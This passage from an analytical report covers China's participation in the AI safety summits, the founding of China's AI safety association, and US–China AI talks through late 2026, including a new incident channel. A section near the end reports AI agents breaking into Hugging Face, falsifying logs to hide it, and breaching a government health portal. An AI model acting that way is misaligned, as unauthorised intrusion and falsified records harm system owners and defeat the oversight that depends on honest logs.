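The chip sales partly support the fear that engagement and export controls would not stay separate. Washington had refused to bargain over the controls in Geneva, but two years later it was relaxing some of them while expanding its contacts with Beijing. The Senate Democrats did not blame AI talks for the change, however, and Trump had trade reasons for wanting a deal. Only a record of what the two sides conceded to each other could show whether discussions of AI risk played any part.

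### A half guest

Beijing had the opposite complaint, that the invitation to Bletchley did not go far enough. China Daily called it "ludicrous" for a country with China's leading role in AI to attend and wait for like-minded countries to make the decisions. On the eve of the summit, Global Times (2023) cited Chinese observers who welcomed the invitation as recognition of their country's "indispensable role" but thought the agenda's "exclusiveness" would limit the results.

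China's treatment on the second day was somewhat better than this suggests. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that, after the summit, China's science ministry said Wu Zhaohui had attended a top-level ministerial meeting, even though Britain had not listed China among the participants. Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain declined to say why. Reuters suggested that protocol may have played a part, since Wu was junior to the others. The claim that he attended comes from his own ministry, which had an interest in making it, though the photograph of him with Donelan places him at Bletchley that day.

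The complaint is fair when applied to Sunak's small closing session. Holding the most sensitive discussions among allies reassured Tokyo and Washington and limited what Chinese officials could learn, but Britain gave up much of the benefit that GovAI had hoped would come from making China a "co-creator". Neither Duncan Smith nor China Daily gave Britain much credit for the compromise. Beijing made inclusion harder by sending a vice-minister, who would have been an awkward guest alongside the American vice-president and the Italian prime minister even if Sunak had wanted him there.

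## What did China's presence at the AI summits produce?

Chinese officials attended all four summits held between November 2023 and February 2026 in the series that began at Bletchley. China endorsed the final texts of Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. It did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul, which described what a dangerous AI system might do more specifically than the other three texts. Bletchley also led to a scientific report with Chinese contributors, and it played some part in the creation of CnAISDA, the association that presents itself as China's AI safety institute.

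### The Declaration and the testing agreement

The Bletchley Declaration is much firmer about the dangers of AI than about the remedies. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants accept that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They name two sources of harm, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text ends with a list of those represented, which were the European Union and 28 countries, including China. It has no signatures, although newspapers speak of countries signing it.

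Before the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the evidence that people in China feared an AI catastrophe had come mostly from scientists. In the declaration, the Chinese government accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm, and the context makes clear that "safety" did not mean censorship. This was a real gain for the engagement camp, though it committed Beijing to little. The participants "resolve" to cooperate and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks through existing international bodies. Each country will build its own policies, which may differ with "national circumstances". The declaration sets no deadlines, only an intention to meet again in 2024, and nobody checks compliance.

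China was absent on the second day, when the practical work began. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary of that session, ten countries and the European Union agreed with ten companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none was Chinese. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models before and after release. They planned to share results, lend each other staff and work towards common methods, in cooperation with governments that had "aligned interests". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do its share of this work.

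These were also only plans, but they gave officials work to start on the following week. Britain seems to have kept Chinese officials out of the discussion of safety and security risks, so China's absence from the plans is poor evidence that Beijing refused to join them. The group was still together on 21 May 2024, when leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which took the Bletchley testing session as its starting point. GovAI had wanted China as a co-creator, but the founding group on testing formed without it.

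### Present in Seoul, absent from the text

The ministers who met in Seoul on 22 May, eight days after the Geneva talks, tried to make the Declaration's warning more specific. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Their two main examples were that a model could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

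China is not among the countries named in the statement's opening paragraph, or among the signatories listed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release issued at the close of the Seoul summit. According to the release, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and took part in that day's safety discussions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement.

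The release does not explain China's absence from the Seoul list. Brazil and Ireland had also joined the Bletchley text and are also missing, although the European Union's name arguably covers Ireland, so absence does not necessarily mean opposition to the contents. Beijing might have disliked the promise to promote "credible external evaluations" of models built at home. It might also have seen little point in a text that assigned much of the work to AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have. Its preference for the United Nations may also have been a factor. This was the only time in the summit series that China was present for a specific safety agreement and did not join it, and it is harder to explain away than the testing session at Bletchley.

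Some Chinese scientists had already gone as far as the ministers. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations that the hosts invited, and its founder, Brian Tse, spoke in the ministers' session. He called for international red lines, tests to warn when a model was approaching them, and agreed responses if it crossed them. He cited a recent meeting in Beijing where Yoshua Bengio and other leading scientists had agreed on five red lines, including deception and autonomous replication, which are both in the Seoul statement. Tse's remarks, which Concordia AI published, show that a bridging organisation had direct access to ministers, but not that it could persuade its own government.

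Sixteen companies signed a separate agreement in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would measure the risks of their models and to set limits beyond which they would not release one. Zhipu.AI was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and two smaller developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined at the Paris summit nine months later. Most of the best-known Chinese companies preferred a domestic version. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and 14 others endorsed safety commitments from an industry alliance close to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. These clearly resemble the Seoul text, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out that the Seoul companies put more weight on defining critical thresholds, the part that could stop a release.

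### Paris and New Delhi

The positions reversed in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, when China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not. The official text of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists China among 58 countries that signed alongside the European Union and the African Union Commission. Beijing also sent a higher-ranking envoy than it had to Bletchley, where Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister, represented it. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo, attended the Paris summit as Xi's special representative.

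Concordia saw the choice of Zhang as a significant step up, and in diplomatic terms it was. But the Paris statement's priorities were access to AI in poorer countries, innovation, jobs, energy and international coordination, with trust and safety as one theme among several. The signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and they did not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted ready by then.

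The text had clear attractions for Beijing. It supported a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the United Nations, China's preferred forum, and listed the World AI Conference, which China holds every year in Shanghai, among the next milestones. According to RTHK (2025), Zhang's speech offered to safeguard security and share achievements in order to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by an attendee, describes the Chinese government delegation as keeping a low profile despite its seniority.

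The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the same summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The summits lost their focus on catastrophic risk, but the French hosts and the new administration in Washington had much more to do with that than China, which sceptics in 2023 had feared would dilute any forum it joined.

In February 2026, China, Britain and the United States all endorsed the India summit's declaration, the first time since Bletchley that all three had endorsed a summit text. The list published with the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 89 names. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counted 88 when the declaration came out. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". One paragraph recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry.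 Elsewhere, the participants mostly "take note of" platforms, playbooks and guiding principles, nearly all labelled voluntary.

The companies' commitments in New Delhi had also moved away from dangerous capabilities. Developers promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages that current models handle poorly. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made clear that Washington had little interest in global governance.

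At the New Delhi summit, China went back to sending a vice-minister, Chen Jiachang of the science ministry. According to a report by I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, he presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for developing countries. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice-dean, served in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency and contributed recommendations on the final documents. The declaration's passage on that subject is mostly about energy. A junior colleague went to a side event on frontier AI safety that Brookings co-hosted, so Chinese and Western specialists were still discussing the summits' original subject, although the declaration had dropped it.

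### The scientific report

A "State of the Science" report was also commissioned at the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament, to collect what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Bengio led the report, which came out in an interim version before the Seoul summit and in its first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025.

Three prominent Chinese scientists helped oversee the report, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sat on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was in the writing group. In Seoul, Tse asked for the report to cover dangerous science more broadly, since the interim version covered the misuse of biology but not of chemistry.

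The International AI Safety Report comes closer than anything else Bletchley started to sustained joint work on frontier risk between China and the West, but it involved individuals rather than governments. No Chinese minister was among those who resolved in Seoul to support future editions. Bengio may not have needed Wu's presence at Bletchley to recruit the report's Chinese contributors, since Zeng had already signed the CAIS statement on extinction and Zhang had convened the Ditchley dialogue with Bengio weeks before the summit. Still, China's invitation to the summit probably made it easier for them to serve on a project that a foreign government was paying for.

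### British contact after Bletchley

In October 2024, Scott Singer of Carnegie urged David Lammy, foreign secretary in the Labour government that had taken office in July, to further develop Britain's bilateral relationship with Beijing on AI safety. His commentary proposed emergency contacts and a common approach to safety assurance.

There is no public sign that Lammy adopted either proposal. The best evidence is a long study of Chinese AI safety diplomacy that Singer published with two colleagues eight months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It mentions only that the British institute had "previously reached out to Chinese organizations", and Singer would surely have said so if the foreign secretary had taken his advice. Private contact may have gone further, but the paper names Singapore, not Britain, as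 the country that had tested models jointly with a Chinese laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### Carnegie's account of CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at a side event of the Paris summit. Singer and his co-authors interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents to find out how the association came about. They make the most detailed argument so far that including China in the summits changed something inside China.

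The paper's account begins with a small group of scientists who started worrying about advanced AI in the late 2010s. They had little official support, although in 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. In 2023 well-known Chinese figures signed the CAIS statement and took part in the Bletchley summit. The paper argues that this made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though a lower priority than economic growth. At Bletchley, the UK and US announced the first AI safety institutes, which gave well-connected Chinese advisers a model to copy and a reason to ask for something similar.

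At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Party documents left the meaning of "safety" open, and the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms. Some people in the field nevertheless took the goal as permission to set up an institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai put in rival bids, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national research network. The launch came months later in Paris, where the organisers brought the rivals together under one name.

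This sequence is plausible and the dates fit, but it is less clear how much of it depended on inviting China. The CAIS statement came out five months before the summit, independently of Sunak. Britain and the United States would presumably have founded their institutes whether or not a Chinese vice-minister attended. The invitation added official cover for Chinese advisers, who could now point out that their own government had accepted the words "catastrophic harm".

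Exclusion may have mattered as well. The Western institutes later formed an international network, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that it initially left China out. DigiChina reads CnAISDA as Beijing's way of getting "a seat at the table". If that is right, Bletchley influenced Chinese policy in two ways. It showed Chinese officials a conversation they wanted to join, and it then led to a network they could not enter without the right kind of institution. Advocates of engagement can claim credit for the first effect, but the second came from the arrangement among allies that GovAI's co-creator argument had warned against.

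### What the association does

CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies. Its founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three research laboratories and two think tanks attached to the industry ministry. It uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was in English only. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and had more than 100 full-time staff.

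Unlike the American and British institutes, the association does not test models. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they were already doing so before it existed, and the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. The association mainly represents China in discussions abroad, and it also advises the government. It has no power over Chinese companies.

The association's standing with the government is uncertain too. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed it, wrote that China had set it up "with government support". Carnegie found the claim credible but could not identify the ministry behind the association, and suggested that it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Concordia noted that state media covered the launch widely but no serving official had publicly endorsed the association. The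 vagueness may suit both Beijing, which can use the association in foreign meetings without taking on any obligation to it, and the members, who avoid a fight over which of them is in charge.

### A seat abroad

Singer and his colleagues concluded that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Much of the evidence supports this, including the launch in Paris and the English-only website. The name also seems to vary with the audience, with "safety" coming before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

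The founders, by contrast, seem to have wanted more than a seat in the international talks. Andrew Yao, who spoke at the launch, had told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The document handed out in Paris called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is close to what the Seoul ministers had agreed without China nine months earlier. France and India had just announced institutes of their own without discussing whether people might lose control of advanced AI, and a body that wanted only a seat could have done the same. On the other hand, the British and American institutes had built their work around such risks, so a Chinese body hoping to work with those institutes had reason to use their vocabulary.

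Both motives were probably necessary. Advisers who feared a catastrophe needed the government's permission, and officials who wanted influence abroad needed experts whom foreigners would take seriously. The association's later work shows which motive has mattered more, since a government worried about frontier models would eventually give such a body staff, money or access to the models.

Carnegie named the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still described obstacles to turning CnAISDA's ambition into influence. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that CnAISDA organised the dialogue at the 2026 conference. CnAISDA had survived and kept its focus on frontier risks, but it was still convening discussions, as it had in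 Paris.

China put more diplomatic effort into creating its own organization. At the 2025 conference Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international AI body, and in July 2026 representatives of 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. No minister had publicly done as much for CnAISDA. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) reports that no major Western democracy joined. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya did, and all three had been at Bletchley. Xi told the conference that China would use laws and standards to keep AI safe and controllable, but his specific pledges were for development. They included a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries and, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), 5,000 training places for people from poorer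 countries.

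## What became of the US–China talks, and why did they return in 2026?

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 ended without a joint statement, as American officials had expected, and each government published its own account. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said at the time that the talks should be judged by whether they continued. They did not continue under Biden. In 2026 Donald Trump's administration, which had rejected much of Biden's approach to AI, began its own talks with Beijing. Trump's decision to hold talks is a useful check on Biden's, because Trump's officials had little sympathy for the people who had argued for talks in 2023.

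### Two accounts of Geneva

Yang Tao, the diplomat who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with the two Americans, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center. He led a Chinese delegation that included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates algorithms and chatbots.

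The American account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), came out the next day and called the discussion "candid and constructive". Watson said the Americans had stressed safe and trustworthy AI, its benefits for poorer countries, and the need to keep talking as part of managing competition. She also mentioned the American complaint about Chinese misuse of AI but did not describe the misuse.

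The Chinese account appeared on the WeChat blog of Yang's department, and Geopolitechs translated it. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI and offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on widely accepted standards. It also protested against American restrictions. According to the account, the two sides agreed only that AI brings both opportunities and risks and that they would carry out the agreement to hold talks that Biden and Xi had made near San Francisco.

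Neither government mentioned biological weapons, loss of control or the comparison of definitions that American officials had planned. The delegations may have discussed all three, but any understanding they reached was too slight for either side to announce.

One explanation is that the two delegations wanted different things from the meeting. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an essay from August 2024, Washington sent specialists in emerging technology who wanted to discuss specific dangers. Beijing saw the meeting as mainly about relations with the United States, and AI governance came second. Many Chinese experts thought the risks the Americans raised were abstract or distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Some suspected that Washington was using talk of risk to keep China in second place. If this is right, better preparation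 would have made the meeting less awkward but would not have given the two sides a common purpose.

Manoj Harjani was kinder in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), written a week after the meeting. He thought that both governments had set the bar low, that meeting at all was a good sign when relations were so tense, and that the talks mattered as a precedent for later ones. His argument is close to Toner's test and has the same weakness as a defence of Geneva, since a precedent matters little if nobody follows it.

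### No second round

There is no public record of a second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Observers had been better at explaining why the talks would be difficult than at foreseeing that they would stop. The Project Syndicate essay predicted that official dialogue would continue, if only as lip service, because each government wanted the rest of the world to see it talking. Harjani considered a suspension but thought Trump might order it, and no regular talks were under way when Trump took office.

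Neither side lost much by letting the talks lapse. Washington had refused to negotiate over Beijing's main grievance and had learned that the Chinese delegation would raise it anyway. Harjani also noted proposals to limit access to cloud computing, on top of the existing controls on chips and those being considered for AI models. A second meeting would probably have begun with the same argument over a longer list of restrictions. With an American election in November, Beijing also had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might be gone by January.

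### The promise about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI after Geneva. At their last meeting, in November 2024, they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, a discussion among non-officials, had reached the same position by that April, and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie had suggested a similar pledge in January. Both came early enough that they could have influenced the agreement.

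It is much harder to show that the unofficial dialogues influenced the outcome. Beijing, not Washington, needed persuading. The United States had made its own commitment in 2022, and Harjani reported that a State Department official publicly urged China to match it in May 2024. The best case for unofficial influence is therefore that Tsinghua's scholars, having agreed to the principle with retired American officials, told Beijing it was safe to accept. That is plausible, since such dialogues are meant to do this. But no Chinese official is on record as saying that it happened, and Hass and Kahl, who had good reason to mention a success, had claimed only to be helping lay the groundwork.

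The connection with Geneva is weaker still. Nuclear weapons appear in neither government's account of the meeting, and neither defence ministry was listed as a participant. Officials from the same foreign ministries may have taken up the subject afterwards. Harjani had identified it as the natural next topic, partly because China's arsenal was growing fast. He cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile. But American diplomats had pressed the subject for two years, so it would have been on the agenda of a presidential meeting with or without a dialogue on AI.

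The promise also required little of either leader, since neither had reason to want a machine to make that decision for him. The agreement gave neither side a way to check what the other had built into its command systems. It mattered mostly because Xi had publicly accepted a limit on military AI, a year after China declined to join the American-led declaration on the subject.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

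In 2025 the two governments were busy with a trade war. The talks that kept it from escalating later gave them a chance to discuss AI again, but AI returned to the agenda only when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 22 May Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the two countries had launched an AI dialogue and that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic. The summit also produced a Board of Trade, a joint body for negotiating tariff cuts on selected goods.

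The first meeting that either government has described came four months later, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts and the new councils for trade and investment. Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the AI talks and agreed on a special channel for serious AI incidents.

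*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Two months later the commerce ministry used the same three stock words for talks about farm produce, so readers can't infer anything from them about how the AI talks went.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump and Xi seem to have approved what their trade negotiators had already prepared.

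The governments then published parallel texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI" throughout. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while Beijing said "in" November. Neither text defined an incident or named the officials who would answer a call.

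As part of the summit package, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the Board of Trade began operating that week. Analysts told CBS that the working groups mattered more than any single result, because they might stop disputes from escalating.

China's foreign and commerce ministries implied different answers to whether the new talks continued those in Geneva. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, that the new mechanism reflected the narrow American approach, with its focus on safety and early warning, more than China's broader one. Guo avoided the comparison, as Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) shows. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said that China was willing to keep in touch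 through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, the foreign ministry's name for the Geneva talks. This wording implied that the 2024 dialogue had resumed after more than two years. The commerce ministry, however, had called the September meeting the first under the trade mechanism, which implied that a new dialogue had begun under different management.

The change in who leads the talks may be an improvement. In 2024 an American technology team faced a Chinese foreign-policy team. In 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng had much the same job of keeping the whole economic relationship from breaking down, so they were less likely to disagree about the purpose of the talks. However, neither is an expert on AI, and public accounts don't show which specialists advised them.

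### Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

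This went further than the American position before Geneva, when an official ruled out "any form of technical collaboration", because comparing methods of testing unreleased models is at least close to technical work. Nobody in Trump's administration acknowledged the shift, and Bessent may have meant only an exchange of published procedures.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the rules on AI chips again, limiting Chinese companies' rental of computing power in foreign data centres. Beijing objected, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* carried a Bloomberg report that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, which was in charge of the AI dialogue, had therefore helped write the measure that Beijing most resented that month. A spying scandal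 at Nvidia, the American chipmaker, had increased pressure for tougher controls, although China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless.

Trump and Xi nevertheless met on 19 November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026). Beijing said the two sides had promised more cooperation on AI and drug controls. Washington had not published its own account when *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, appeared.

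Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

If Xi agreed to it, the understanding is much broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) makes this comparison and also points out that Bessent did not explain what counts as involvement. A commander could approve a whole operation and let the machines choose targets, or could have to confirm each strike, and either would fit his description. China's foreign ministry had mentioned human control of AI but no limits on weapons. According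 to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the arrangement would work.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explained to VOA why the missing definition matters. The Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Under wartime pressure, commanders on either side could start accepting whatever a machine recommends unless someone has specified in advance which decisions people must make. Requiring only that a human be involved somewhere in the process would not prevent that.

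Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations on AI. At the summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Perhaps he accepts rules that two presidents agree on but opposes rules written by an international body. That position would suit the dialogue his treasury secretary was building, but would leave little room for the United Nations process that Beijing says it prefers.

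### The round promised for November

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have counted as the November exchange. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. UDN gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had been settling the agenda, participants and topics online and in person.

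It is uncertain whether the delegations met on that date, or what they discussed if they did. A meeting would have barely satisfied Toner's test for the new series, since September and November are only two months apart and Geneva was also meant to have a follow-up. A missed date would be less informative, because the governments could have moved the meeting to December, when the presidents planned to see each other again, and a short delay during a dispute over chips would not be surprising.

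Trade talks did go ahead as scheduled. The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, so both sides may want to start there and show results.

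By December the two countries were preparing for the G20 summit in Miami on the 14th and 15th. Washington had just proposed new duties of up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods, and The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) described both sides as stockpiling bargaining chips. Their trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027.

### What brought Washington back

Much of the autumn's press coverage linked the talks to accidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

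These incidents cannot explain why the dialogue began, because Trump and Xi launched it in May, but they explain the incident channel much better. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have no quick way of knowing whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. After July, officials could point to an example. The breaches probably gave a vague dialogue its first definite task and made it more urgent.

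The Treasury's role suggests that trade helped bring the talks back. Bessent led for Washington on China, the first AI meeting took place during his trade negotiations, and the results were announced in the same package as tariffs and farm purchases. The talks also gave Beijing a way to stay close to the friendlier part of Trump's administration. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thought that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. A president who meets his counterpart four times in a year also needs something to announce each time, and a dialogue requires relatively few concessions.

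But the evidence shows only that trade officials handled the AI talks, not that either side made a concession to get them. If Beijing hoped the talks would soften the chip rules, the rules of 16 November would have disappointed it. If Washington meant the talks as a reward for Chinese behaviour on trade, it was odd to offer them while proposing new tariffs. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Most likely, the trade channel was the one that worked, and AI was added to it once both presidents wanted to discuss it. Why they wanted to is less clear. In his New York speech, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun "at President Trump's direction", as the Russian state agency reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The aims he gave there, protection from shared risks and fewer misunderstandings, would suit a dialogue begun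 in almost any recent year, so they do little to explain why this one began in 2026.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead in AI gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions, an explanation that fits Trump's general outlook. In 2023, Matt Clifford gave nearly the opposite explanation for Beijing's interest, saying he thought China came to the table because it felt behind. Both could be true, since they concern different sides, but together they show how easily observers can use the balance of power to explain a decision after it is made.

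Expert advice is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Experts had suggested a hotline two years before the governments adopted one. The Project Syndicate essay cited the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis and said that Chinese and American leaders had ample grounds to do the same. But because of that precedent, a hotline is also the first thing almost any official would think of, so its adoption is weak evidence that anybody had read the essay.

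Some experts added detail to a plan that officials had already announced, as analysts had done between Woodside and Geneva. In October, Brookings hosted a discussion on how to run the dialogue, which the Chinese state-run China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In a Caixin article published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had named the testing of unreleased models as a subject two weeks earlier.

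The return of the talks is evidence that the analyses of 2023 were not necessary for them to happen. Trump's officials had come to office with a different view of AI safety. In Paris, JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing" about it, and Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails in September 2026. The administration agreed to talks anyway, through trade officials outside the circle of AI specialists who had made the earlier arguments. The two governments are rivals with the most powerful AI systems, and their presidents meet often, which apparently gives them strong reasons to discuss AI whoever is advising them.

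The comparison has limits. Trump's decision was not fully independent of Biden's, because Beijing had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and sent officials to Geneva. The technology had also changed. An administration could agree to a hotline in 2026 because of accidents that had not happened in 2023, when analysts had to ask governments to act on predictions. The 2026 case shows that the talks could have come about without the earlier analyses, but not that they would have come in November 2023.

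### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He told a panel at the Council that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to be careful about what it shares. He still thought the talks could help the two governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

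Even the more hopeful experts VOA interviewed hoped for little more. Chan expected the channel to focus on accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown thought the realistic goal for the November round was for each side to describe the risks it saw and what it could do about them at home. American officials had planned roughly the same for Geneva.

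Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, was more hopeful than McGuire about an incident channel, which he thought could stay useful even in periods of high tension. In his view, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about something it hasn't heard of. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and have technical staff handle the warnings. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger for a warning. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, since a full report of a breach might reveal how a company's model works or where a country's networks are weak.

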